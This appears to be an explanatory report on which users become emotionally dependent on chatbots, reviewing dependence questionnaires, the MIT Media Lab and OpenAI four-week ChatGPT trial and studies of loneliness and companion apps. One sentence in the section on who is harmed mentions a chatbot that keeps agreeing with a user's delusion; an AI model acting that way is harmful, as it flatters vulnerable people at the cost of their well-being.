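# Which users are most susceptible to emotional dependence on chatbots, and why

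## What emotional dependence on a chatbot means and how it is measured

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. In severe cases, people also lose some control over how much they use it. Dependence can develop with companion chatbots such as Replika or Character.AI, which companies offer mainly for friendship, romance or role-play. It can also develop with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, which people mostly use for help with tasks but some come to use for company. Most users of either kind show little sign of dependence.

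Researchers can only partly say which users are most susceptible to emotional dependence on chatbots. Surveys repeatedly link dependence to loneliness (the felt gap between the social connection a person wants and has), attachment anxiety (a lasting tendency to fear rejection and seek reassurance in close relationships), and anthropomorphism (attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human). But most of these surveys questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether loneliness leads to dependence or results from it. Studies that followed people for longer do not all agree, and in at least one study personal traits explained little. Researchers also use the word "dependence" for several different things, which makes their results hard to compare.

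### Trust, reliance, attachment, problematic use, dependence

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT about his taxes. He trusts it if he expects its answers to be right, and he relies on it if he files his return with its figures. Some months later, he is telling it about his divorce. If the conversations comfort him and he misses them when he can't get online, he is attached to the chatbot, meaning he feels emotionally close to it. His use is problematic if he finds it hard to regulate and it interferes with other parts of his life, for example if he stays up until three most nights, keeps promising himself to stop and starts missing work. He is emotionally dependent on the chatbot if he feels he can't face an evening without it and becomes frantic during an outage.

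One of these does not necessarily lead to the next. Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues studied Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or worried that they were. The university announced the study in *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). Some of the posters treated the chatbot as a friend or lover. Others, according to Neuroscience News, were caught in never-ending loops of asking questions and getting answers. This second group may well have problematic use without an emotional bond.

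In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of 51 papers, Yan (2026) makes similar distinctions but reserves "dependence" for people with impaired control or some harm to their daily functioning. By that definition, the man who panics during an outage but still gets to work on time is attached but not dependent. Many researchers would count him as at least somewhat dependent, because their questionnaires measure need and distress.

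How often someone uses a chatbot does not by itself show whether they are emotionally dependent on it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people with similar amounts of use can be using a chatbot for casual enjoyment, for a bit of extra reassurance, or as a central way of managing their emotions. An hour a night may be a hobby for one person and the only way another can calm down enough to sleep. Someone who uses a chatbot for only ten minutes a day could also be dependent if they cannot do without it.

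Published studies don't apply these definitions consistently. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers used the terms interchangeably. In 2025, one team wrote that scientists now recognize AI dependency as a form of behavioral addiction, while another wrote that dependence is generally less severe than addiction. A third team said it was studying "reliance" but defined it as something closer to emotional bonding. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* defines dependence as handing over one's own thinking, so a student could score high without feeling anything for the chatbot.

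### The questionnaires

There is no official diagnosis of chatbot dependence, so researchers mostly identify it by questionnaire. Three come up often.

The Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) has nine items. It originally measured dependence on another person, and chatbot researchers adapted it by replacing the person with the chatbot. The adapted items cover distress at being separated from the chatbot and the sense of needing it. Respondents rate each item from 1 to 5, and the average is the score. Of the three, this scale comes closest to measuring emotional dependence as defined above. However, unlike a partner, who is sometimes away, ChatGPT is nearly always available, so many respondents have to guess how a separation would feel.

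The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale measures how well people control their use of ChatGPT. Its eleven items, again rated from 1 to 5, cover signs like those known from research on gambling and gaming. A similar questionnaire about conversational AI, described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, includes an item on trying and failing to cut back. Two different research teams have published a scale under the name Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. Yan criticizes one for focusing heavily on pathology without evidence yet that high scores are linked to actual impairment, and the other for combining distinct motives into a single score. Someone who compulsively opens ChatGPT to check homework can get the same score as someone who does it to hear a kind word.

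Many researchers measure loneliness with a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. In the eight-item version, people rate statements such as "I lack companionship" and "I feel left out" from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Two of the statements, including "I can find companionship when I want it", indicate less loneliness, so researchers reverse their scores before adding up the total, which ranges from 8 to 32. A shorter version has three questions with three possible answers each. None of the eight statements contains the word "lonely", which helps with people who would rather not admit to it. One weakness for chatbot research is that a person who confides in Replika every night may or may not agree that "there is no one I can turn to", depending on whether they count Replika as someone they can turn to.

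Most people score near the bottom of the two dependence-related scales, as they did in a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 participants. A trait that "predicts dependence" may therefore only distinguish people who average 1.1 from people who average 1.5, with nobody in either group in trouble. A small rise in the average can also come from a large rise in a few people.

Dozens of other scales exist, and they measure different things. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto built over five studies with 1,259 participants. It covers felt closeness, use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI, so a high score does not indicate loss of control. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) note that researchers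 often borrow dependence scales from work on other technology addictions or write their own, and that such scales can fail to distinguish emotional dependence from needing the tool to get things done.

This would be a technicality if the same people scored high on everything. They don't seem to. Dagnino and colleagues re-sorted their 37 studies by what the questionnaires really measured, ignoring what the researchers had called it, and the associated traits shifted with the measure:

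| What the questionnaire measured | Traits and circumstances that went with higher scores |
|---|---|
| Addiction-like or compulsive use | Depression, loneliness, social anxiety, escapism, low self-esteem, younger age, being male |
| Handing over one's thinking | Academic stress, expectations of better performance, trust in AI |
| Psychological and emotional dependence | Loneliness, anxious attachment, anthropomorphism, seeing the AI as warm and always available |

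A list of "risk factors for AI dependence" that pools all three kinds of study will not describe any particular group of users. The evidence is also narrow, since 17 of the 37 studies came from China and 20 had college or university students as participants.

### Who starts, who becomes dependent, who is harmed

"Susceptible", like "dependence", has several meanings. It can mean likely to start using a chatbot for company, likely to become dependent after starting, or likely to come to harm. Studies often don't distinguish between these meanings.

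An invented example shows how much that matters. Take 1,000 lonely people and 1,000 people who are not lonely.

| | Lonely | Not lonely |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Use a chatbot for company | 200 | 50 |
| Become dependent on it | 20 | 5 |
| Dependent, as a share of the whole group | 2% | 0.5% |
| Dependent, as a share of those who use it for company | 10% | 10% |

A researcher who surveys all 2,000 people will find that the lonely are four times as likely to be dependent, while one who surveys only the 250 users will find that loneliness makes no difference. Both findings are correct, because in this example loneliness makes people more likely to use the chatbot but doesn't make users more likely to become dependent. Loneliness is therefore useful for predicting who will download a companion app, but not for identifying which of a company's existing users need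 help.

Real studies fall on one side or the other of this divide. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions to see how loneliness relates to intimacy with the companion. Everyone in the sample had already started, so the results bear on what happens among users and cannot show who becomes one. (Intimacy is not dependence either.)

Emotional dependence and harm do not always occur together. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90 percent reported loneliness and 90 percent also felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Some of them may have been both attached and better off. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an AI companion gets a personality update. The company's decision caused this harm,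 though the users' attachment made them vulnerable to it. A person can also be harmed without being dependent, for instance if a chatbot keeps agreeing with a delusion.

### What the different kinds of study can show

Most research on this subject is cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measure everything at one point in time. If lonelier people in such a study are also more dependent, there are at least three possible explanations: loneliness led to dependence, dependence led to loneliness, or something else, such as a recent bereavement, led to both.

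In a longitudinal study, researchers measure the same people at two or more times, so they can check whether people who are lonelier in January tend to become more dependent by June. This helps show which came first, though a bereavement could still have caused both. The label "longitudinal" is not always reliable. *Only time will tell*, a summary by the German research centre RC Trust, reports that Pi and Hunter reviewed 17 longitudinal studies of AI companionship and found that none defined the term and few tracked change during the study. Yan points out that a survey is not longitudinal just because its participants have used an app for years.

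Repeated measurement is especially important with chatbots that remember their users. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue that a user's five-hundredth conversation is with a meaningfully different chatbot from their tenth, because their earlier conversations helped to shape it. The paper is theoretical and contains no new data. If they are right, susceptibility partly builds up as a person uses a particular chatbot, and a single questionnaire at the start would miss that part.

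In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by chance to different conditions, such as a chatbot with a warm voice or one that only writes text. Chance makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a sufficiently large difference at the end points to the condition as the cause. This is the strongest design, but researchers cannot randomize how lonely participants are. When they report that lonelier participants ended up more dependent, that comparison is observational, even though it comes from an experiment.

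Studies of emotional dependence on chatbots often report standardized coefficients, which give the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a change of one standard deviation in a predictor. (The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.) If the coefficient for loneliness is 0.20 and dependence scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5, people one standard deviation lonelier score 0.12 points higher on dependence. If loneliness is the only predictor, squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation in dependence associated with loneliness, here 4 percent. An effect of that size may matter across millions of users, but it is nearly useless for identifying which individuals are dependent.

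A moderator is a trait that makes the link between two other things stronger or weaker. Ciriello and colleagues tested one: they proposed that insecure attachment changes how strongly loneliness goes with intimacy. Researchers usually test for this by multiplying the two predictors together:

dependence = b₀ + b₁ × loneliness + b₂ × anxiety + b₃ × (loneliness × anxiety)

The slope for loneliness is then b₁ + b₃ × anxiety, so it depends on a person's attachment anxiety. With made-up values of 0.25 for b₁ and 0.15 for b₃, the slope is 0.10 for someone one standard deviation below average in attachment anxiety and 0.40 for someone one standard deviation above.

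A mediation model is a proposed causal chain. For example, attachment anxiety might lead people to bond with a chatbot, and the bond might then lead to problematic use. Researchers estimate the strength of each link and multiply the two estimates to get the indirect effect. If the first is 0.5 and the second 0.4, the indirect effect is 0.20. The direct effect is the association between anxiety and problematic use that remains after accounting for the bond. Cross-sectional data can't show that dependence develops this way, because the researchers chose the direction of each link. In a simple three-variable model like this one, the reverse chain, from problematic use through the bond to anxiety, fits the same data equally well.

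### The dispute over "attachment" and "addiction"

Some psychologists think the field has used both of these words carelessly. Dolan explains that in attachment theory, a person with a true attachment bond wants to stay close to the other, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers on separation. Liking a chatbot and talking to it every day does not meet that standard. In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies had not demonstrated either such a bond or a distinct behavioral addiction. The team describes a wide spectrum of involvement, rather than the single path from warm feelings to disorder that others had assumed.

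Twelve studies is a small set, and some of them concern robots, which are physically present with people in a way that apps are not. The team had also lost the logs of its original search, and it describes the set as non-exhaustive. Yan's larger review has similar weaknesses, since Yan worked alone, kept no complete search history and left out preprints, but its findings are similar. Of its 51 papers, 22 reported first-hand evidence on the correlates or effects of chatbot use. Yan rated 16 of those as weak evidence of cause and effect and six as moderate, and none of the 22 supported a firm causal model. Both reviews establish that researchers have not yet shown these things, but this doesn't mean that chatbot addiction does not exist.

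Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, go further and question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sensible idea. They count at least four scales for it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorder, and they place these scales in a long history of panics about new technology. Borrowing those criteria can mislead, because needing more and more of a drug is a warning sign, whereas a programmer who uses ChatGPT more each month may have found more uses for it. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues want convincing evidence of negative consequences and impaired control before anyone calls the behavior addictive.

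By contrast, *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026), a viewpoint article based on emerging clinical observations, proposes treating intensive chatbot use within a behavioral addiction framework. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* notes that users reacted with grief, anger and distress when Replika removed its erotic role-play, and likens this to withdrawal. But people also grieve for friends and pets without having been addicted to them. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* similarly suggests that distress after the sudden loss of a digital support may be an expected response, and perhaps a matter for consumer protection. The editorial on irreplaceable AI offers a way, so far only proposed, to distinguish withdrawal from expected distress. Researchers would look for people who repeatedly fail to adapt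 when a particular AI relationship changes, and test whether that failure predicts lasting distress better than the strength of the bond does.

The best reply to the skeptics is that people suffer and need help whether or not a diagnostic manual ever lists their condition. Shen's team compared 334 posts with six components of behavioral addiction, including conflict and relapse. They found people who could not stop thinking about the chatbot, who became anxious or upset when they tried to quit, and whose work, studies or relationships were getting worse. These findings partly meet the skeptics' demand for evidence of impaired control and negative consequences, at least for these users. The study cannot show how many others are like them, or what they were like before they started, because Shen's team sought out users who already thought they might be addicted.

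## The four-week ChatGPT trial that measured many traits at once

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. To learn who becomes dependent, the researchers studied ordinary adults instead of self-described addicts, gave everyone the same chatbot and measured them more than once. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

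Participants who already felt some dependence after the first week were the most likely to feel it at the end. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT, trusted it more or saw it as a friend also tended to be more dependent. But dependence was low on average, and the trial can't show that heavier use caused dependence.

### How the trial worked

The researchers enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. They asked each participant to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

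The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. Some people typed, some talked to a "neutral" voice instructed to behave more professionally, and others talked to an "engaging" voice instructed to be more responsive and expressive. These instructions changed the content of ChatGPT's answers as well as its tone. Within each of these three groups, some people could talk about anything, some got a new personal prompt each day, such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life," and others got a new prompt each day on a neutral subject, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. About 109 people in each condition finished the trial.

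The average participant was 40 years old. Slightly more than half were women, and nearly half had a full-time job. About 47 percent already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week, but 72 percent had never used a companion chatbot. The results therefore apply much more to fairly ordinary adult users than to teenagers or people devoted to their Replika.

The researchers asked all participants to use ChatGPT, whether they were lonely or sociable, so the trial comes closer than most surveys to showing who becomes dependent after starting. However, it had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time spent socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

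There was no measurement of dependence before the trial began, either. The researchers first measured it after a week of use, when the average was 1.45 on the scale from 1 to 5. They then estimated a model of roughly this form:

final dependence = b₀ + b₁ × dependence after week 1 + b₂ × daily use + terms for voice, topic, age and gender

The model shows who became more or less dependent between the first and fourth weeks. If a trait makes people dependent within days, the week-one score already reflects most of its effect, so the trait may look unimportant.

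### Which traits went with dependence

The week-one score was by far the strongest predictor of the final one, with a coefficient of 0.76. Most of the difference between two people after a week was still there three weeks later. A company could therefore use a short questionnaire after a week to identify many of the people who would score high after a month, and check on them. The early score does little to explain why those people scored high. Some of them probably felt that way before the trial, given how many were already regular users.

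People who had used companion chatbots before also tended to end up more dependent. They may be more inclined to bond with software, or they may have learned from that earlier experience to use ChatGPT as a companion. The trial can't separate these explanations.

Participants who trusted ChatGPT more were more dependent on it at the end, as were those who felt more "social attraction" to it, meaning that they saw it as a friend who could fit into their personal life. These opinions may not have made people susceptible, because opinions of a chatbot change with use. Someone who looks forward to an evening conversation with ChatGPT may start to call it a friend for that reason, and seeing it as a friend would then be a sign of growing dependence, not a cause.

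Age made almost no difference. In their March 2025 version, Fang and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.02 in the text, with older participants slightly more dependent, but 0.003 in the regression table, which is not statistically significant. Even the larger figure would mean a difference of only 0.02 points between people about twelve years apart in age. Women ended the trial socializing slightly less with other people than men did, but this is a separate outcome from dependence.

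Participants who heard a voice of the opposite gender were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the trial than others. The researchers had randomly assigned a voice resembling either a man's or a woman's, which makes a causal reading more plausible here than it is for trust or friendship. But they looked at many traits and four outcomes, and about one in twenty tests will come out significant at the usual threshold even if no real links exist. Researchers would need to replicate the finding before anyone designs a product around it.

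People describing this trial most often get attachment wrong. Participants with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were *lonelier* at the end, but Fang and colleagues did not report that they were more dependent on ChatGPT. The mistake is easy to make because the March abstract names attachment and trust, then loneliness and dependence, in a single sentence, and a reader has to notice the word "respectively" to pair them correctly. MIT Media Lab's public summary, *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, is less precise. It groups people with a strong tendency for attachment with people who saw the AI as a friend, and describes both as more likely to experience "negative effects".

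The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the loneliness result can't be blamed on ChatGPT either. People who become strongly attached to others might have grown lonelier that month anyway.

### Why the results changed between versions

In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that among people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, those who used either of its two voice modes were less dependent than those who typed. Those given personal prompts were less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Dependence also rose more steeply with longer use when the topics were not personal. The two findings about topics attracted interest because one might expect talking about feelings to create a need for more of it.

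The revised version, retitled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, has a very different main result. In the abstract, the researchers report no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but they still report that people who voluntarily used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, regardless of condition. Among personal characteristics, they name trust and social attraction, which were associated with higher dependence and more problematic use.

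The abstract no longer mentions attachment. It also leaves out age, gender, earlier use of companion chatbots and the gender of the voice. Abstracts leave out a lot, so these omissions don't mean that those results disappeared. Trust and social attraction are the ones in which the researchers have shown continued confidence.

Fang and colleagues give no reason in the abstract for the change, but it was probably made because the March analysis seems to have counted every participant five times. The March regression table lists 4,896 "residual degrees of freedom", which is the number of data points minus the number of quantities the model estimates. With 981 participants, the figure should be below 981. The model estimated nine quantities: a constant, the starting score, two effects of voice, two of topic, and one each for age, gender and daily use. Counting each participant five times gives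 4,905 data points, and subtracting nine gives exactly 4,896.

Counting someone five times adds no information, but the software treats the copies as different people. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in the estimates, therefore come out too small by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five), though they can be roughly corrected. The p-values below give the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

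| March 2025 result for dependence | Coefficient | Reported p-value | Rough p-value with each person counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with typing | −0.07 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |
| Engaging voice, compared with typing | −0.11 | below 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Personal topics, compared with open-ended ones | −0.06 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Additional effect of longer use when topics were not personal | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.22 |

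(The figure of 0.01 assumes that the estimates for the two voices were about equally uncertain.)

Only the engaging voice still has a p-value below 0.05, and there is a separate reason to doubt that result. The March model compared people who had spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, but the conditions affected how long people spent. Those who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while those with the engaging voice averaged 6.16. At six minutes a day, the model was therefore comparing someone keener than most typists with someone about average for the engaging voice, which could make typing look worse for dependence even if it made no difference.

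Claims that this trial shows voice protects people, or that impersonal conversations are the risky kind, rely on the March version. The Media Lab summary also relies on that version and still describes non-personal conversations as tending to increase dependence.

### What the time people spent can and cannot show

The link with time spent is much more robust. In the March version, participants who used ChatGPT more each day were more dependent at the end (coefficient 0.10), and this link is strong enough to hold after correcting for counting people five times. They also had slightly more problematic use (0.04), were slightly lonelier (0.03) and socialized slightly less (−0.05).

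A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), ranks participants in the same trial by how much they used ChatGPT and divides them into ten groups of about 98 people. The top tenth showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less socializing. The paper reports a similar pattern in data from ordinary ChatGPT users. Grouping participants by usage is a useful check on the coefficient of 0.10, which assumes that dependence rises by the same amount with each additional minute. It can show whether a link is mainly due to the heaviest users.

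The top tenth of participants by usage were not heavy users by most standards, since even the heaviest averaged under 28 minutes a day. The group was also small, at about eleven people per condition if spread evenly. It probably contained a disproportionate number of people in the voice conditions, because they tended to use ChatGPT for longer.

The trial can't show whether using ChatGPT more makes people dependent, because the researchers randomized the voice and the topic but let people decide how long to continue. Someone who begins to need ChatGPT in the second week will probably use it more in the third, in which case dependence caused the use. Or a participant may have lost a job in the second week, which gave him more free time and more reason to want company. The model accounts for how dependent people were after the first week, but not for anything that happened to them later. MIT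 Media Lab also cautions that the study's design does not allow causal conclusions about these personal factors or about time spent.

The data allow one rough test of whether spending more time with ChatGPT causes dependence. People randomly assigned to the engaging voice spent about 40 percent more time with ChatGPT than the people who typed. If time causes dependence, they should have become more dependent, but the revised analysis showed no significant difference. This is weak evidence against a strong effect of time. The increase was under two minutes a day, so its effect might be too small to detect, and the voice itself could have reduced dependence. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomize time itself, for instance by asking one group to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day and another for an hour.

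Use was also only partly voluntary, because participants were told to spend at least five minutes a day with ChatGPT. They averaged 5.32 minutes. People who typed averaged less than the minimum, and the least active participant spent about one minute a day. Some of the variation in use must therefore reflect how conscientiously people followed instructions, which has little to do with wanting ChatGPT's company.

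### How large the effects were

The coefficients in this trial are only partly standardized, because the researchers expressed daily use in standard deviations but left dependence in points on a scale from 1 to 5. A coefficient of 0.10 therefore means that someone whose daily use was one standard deviation above average scored a tenth of a point higher than an average user with the same starting score. For someone two standard deviations above average, the difference is a fifth of a point. On a nine-item questionnaire, that amounts to answering about two items one step higher, such as choosing 2 instead of 1 on an item about needing the chatbot.

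The average score was 1.45, so dependence is unlikely to have been widespread. But the standard deviation was 0.73, larger than the distance between the average and the bottom of the scale, which is possible only if a minority scored well above everyone else. This minority matters most here, and a coefficient for the whole group describes them poorly.

The average participant used ChatGPT for only 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, so it is also unclear how much dependence to expect. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. A weak effect in this trial is compatible with a much stronger one among people who talk to a companion for hours every night, but also with no such effect if those people were different to begin with.

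Finally, 61 percent of the people who enrolled are missing from the results. If people who disliked ChatGPT were more likely to leave, the remaining participants would be more prone to dependence than the original group. If people left because the conversations upset them or because they noticed they were becoming too involved, the trial would have lost some of the most susceptible. Those who stayed for all 28 days may also be unusually good at keeping to a routine, and may therefore be better than most at regulating their chatbot use. And if more people dropped out of some conditions than others, the nine groups were no longer as similar as random assignment had made them at the start.

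## Loneliness and having few close relationships

Lonely people are more likely than others to turn to a chatbot for company, but among chatbot users, loneliness poorly predicts who becomes dependent. Some heavily involved users are less lonely than average, and many lonely users have no particular problem with their chatbot. Experiments have also had mixed results on whether chatbots relieve loneliness. The results tend to be more favorable when researchers ask people right after a conversation than when they ask weeks or months later.

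### How loneliness could lead to dependence

Suppose a woman moves to a new city, where she has nobody to talk to in the evenings. She tries Replika, which answers at any hour and never seems bored. She feels better for a while, so she keeps returning in the evenings. Months later, a colleague invites her to dinner, and she says no because she would rather stay in with Replika. She now has fewer people to turn to than she might have had, so she needs Replika more.

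Loneliness often comes before social use of chatbots, and people's mood improves right after a conversation with one. It is less certain that this relief brings them back. Findings conflict on the most important step, whether chatbot use leads people to spend less time with others, which would turn a comforting habit into a downward spiral. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), users who confided more in their chatbots also spent less time with people in person. But Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to text with a companion chatbot or to play word games for 10 minutes a day. After 21 days, they found no significant effect on people's social health and relationships, though 10 minutes a day may be too little to reduce the time people spend with others.

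### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people how lonely they felt before and after a single session of talking to an AI companion, talking to a person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. The AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. It also helped more than participants had predicted. In another experiment, an AI companion consistently reduced loneliness over seven days.

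People who report feeling lonely before a conversation may guess what the researchers hope to hear afterward. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they asked about loneliness only at the end, and participants who had talked to the AI companion still reported less loneliness than the others.

They also tested why chatbots relieve loneliness, by comparing an empathetic companion with an assistant that expressed no empathy and with a bot that could do only a few basic tasks. Competent conversation helped, but feeling heard explained more of the relief. If that is right, a chatbot gives lonely people a feeling they have too little of, and those who can't get it elsewhere have the most reason to come back.

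Older research gave little reason to expect such good results. De Freitas and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, from 2011 and 2021. These found that high-quality, one-on-one contact with another person reduced loneliness most, while robot pets and some other technologies had no significant effect. Both are too old to include chatbots that can hold a convincing conversation about personal problems.

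A more recent trial, *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It studied 296 students in their first semester of university. For two weeks, some texted every day with a randomly chosen fellow student, others texted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal friend who listens, checks in and validates feelings, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. But only those who had texted with another student were less lonely at the end, and Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

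The comparison with human partners was not entirely fair. Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026) notes that the paired students met briefly in person before they started texting. Unlike Sam, a fellow student can also invite someone to a party. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) says it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting and the parties might explain why students did better with a human partner, but not why chatting with Sam was no better than writing one sentence a day, which a poor memory might explain.

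The two sets of experiments may be compatible, because they measured loneliness over different periods. De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt around the time of a conversation, whereas Li and colleagues gave students the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and again on day 15. A chatbot could make someone feel a little better each evening without their having any more friends after two weeks.

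After the trial, a third of the students in the human pairs exchanged contact details to stay in touch, while very few of those who had talked to Sam kept doing so, even though Sam had improved their mood. But these students weren't very lonely to begin with, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks AI companions might be more valuable for isolated people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, nobody knows yet whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who may also be the most vulnerable to harm.

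### Which comes first

To find out whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse, Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes over the previous four months, which included advice on life decisions as well as companionship and regular social conversation. Between 26 and 30 percent reported some social use in each survey.

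Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. One was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt. The other was a broader measure of how socially connected they were. The results differed:

| Measure | Did lonelier people use chatbots more four months later? | Were people who used chatbots more lonelier four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Single question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
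| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant link |

The finding that loneliness comes before chatbot use is more solid than the finding that chatbot use comes before loneliness, because the first appears with both measures and the second depends on one question.

Dunn's explanation is that the two measures change at different speeds. How isolated people feel can shift within a few months, while how connected they are is closer to a stable part of how they see themselves, which she wouldn't expect a chatbot to reshape. This is plausible, but the link could also be almost equally strong on both measures and reach statistical significance on only one. The analysis was exploratory, which makes a chance result more likely, and Folk and Dunn urge caution for that reason.

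The researchers also checked for several major life events, including moving house, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent. None of these was associated with a later increase in chatbot use, but a slower change, such as worsening depression, could still have led to both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

A study of Reddit posts by Replika users, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), has the same difficulty. The users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. But the 18 users the researchers interviewed often said they had turned to an AI companion when they were lonely or grieving, or when a relationship was breaking down. People who start using Replika after a breakup will probably write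 some lonely posts whether or not it helps them.

### People with few close relationships

Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and their colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. They published the study in Nature Human Behaviour as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), after an earlier version called *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025). The researchers asked people about their feelings and measured their social networks by asking how many relatives and friends they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters.

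In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), just under 12 percent of users chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but slightly over half described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". More than 80 percent of the donated sessions involved seeking emotional or social support, though this figure may not be typical because people chose which chats to donate. Still, a company that only asked users whether they had come for companionship would miss many who see their chatbot as a friend or partner.

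People with fewer close relationships were more likely to choose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. Those who chose it also scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than other users. (The paper calls its coefficients standardized, but the intercepts of about 4.5 show that well-being is in questionnaire points.) Companionship was also linked to lower well-being, though somewhat less strongly, when the researchers identified it from people's descriptions of their chatbot or from their chats.

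Zhang and colleagues also report that the gap in well-being was wider among people who used chatbots more intensively. This was because, among people who used chatbots mainly for reasons other than companionship, well-being was 0.30 points higher for each standard deviation of intensity. Companionship users were about equally unhappy however much they used their chatbots, with a difference of practically zero (0.30 − 0.31) per standard deviation. The coefficients therefore do not show that lonely people who use Character.AI more are worse off.

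Among companionship users, each standard deviation increase in willingness to tell chatbots personal things was associated with well-being about 0.30 points lower, whereas for everyone else disclosure was associated with slightly higher well-being. Both this result and the one for intensity were significant only when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main reason for using chatbots, so the comparison depends on about 130 companionship users. Neither was significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions.

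For people with few close relationships, the study contains good news and bad news. The bad news is that using a chatbot for companionship went with lower well-being about as much for them as for people with many friends. If chatbots made up for missing friends, one would expect the isolated to do better out of them. (The estimate is imprecise, so a moderate difference remains possible.)

Intensive chatbot use in general went with higher well-being, and more so for people with small networks. The slope was about 0.36 for people one standard deviation below the average network size and 0.14 for those one standard deviation above. Stanford HAI's summary wrongly reports that intense use among people with smaller networks went with poor well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefits of having friends, but it fits equally well with the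 idea that chatbots partly compensate people who have few friends. Five of the seven questions used to measure intensity are about emotional connection to chatbots and their place in daily life, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean many hours of use.

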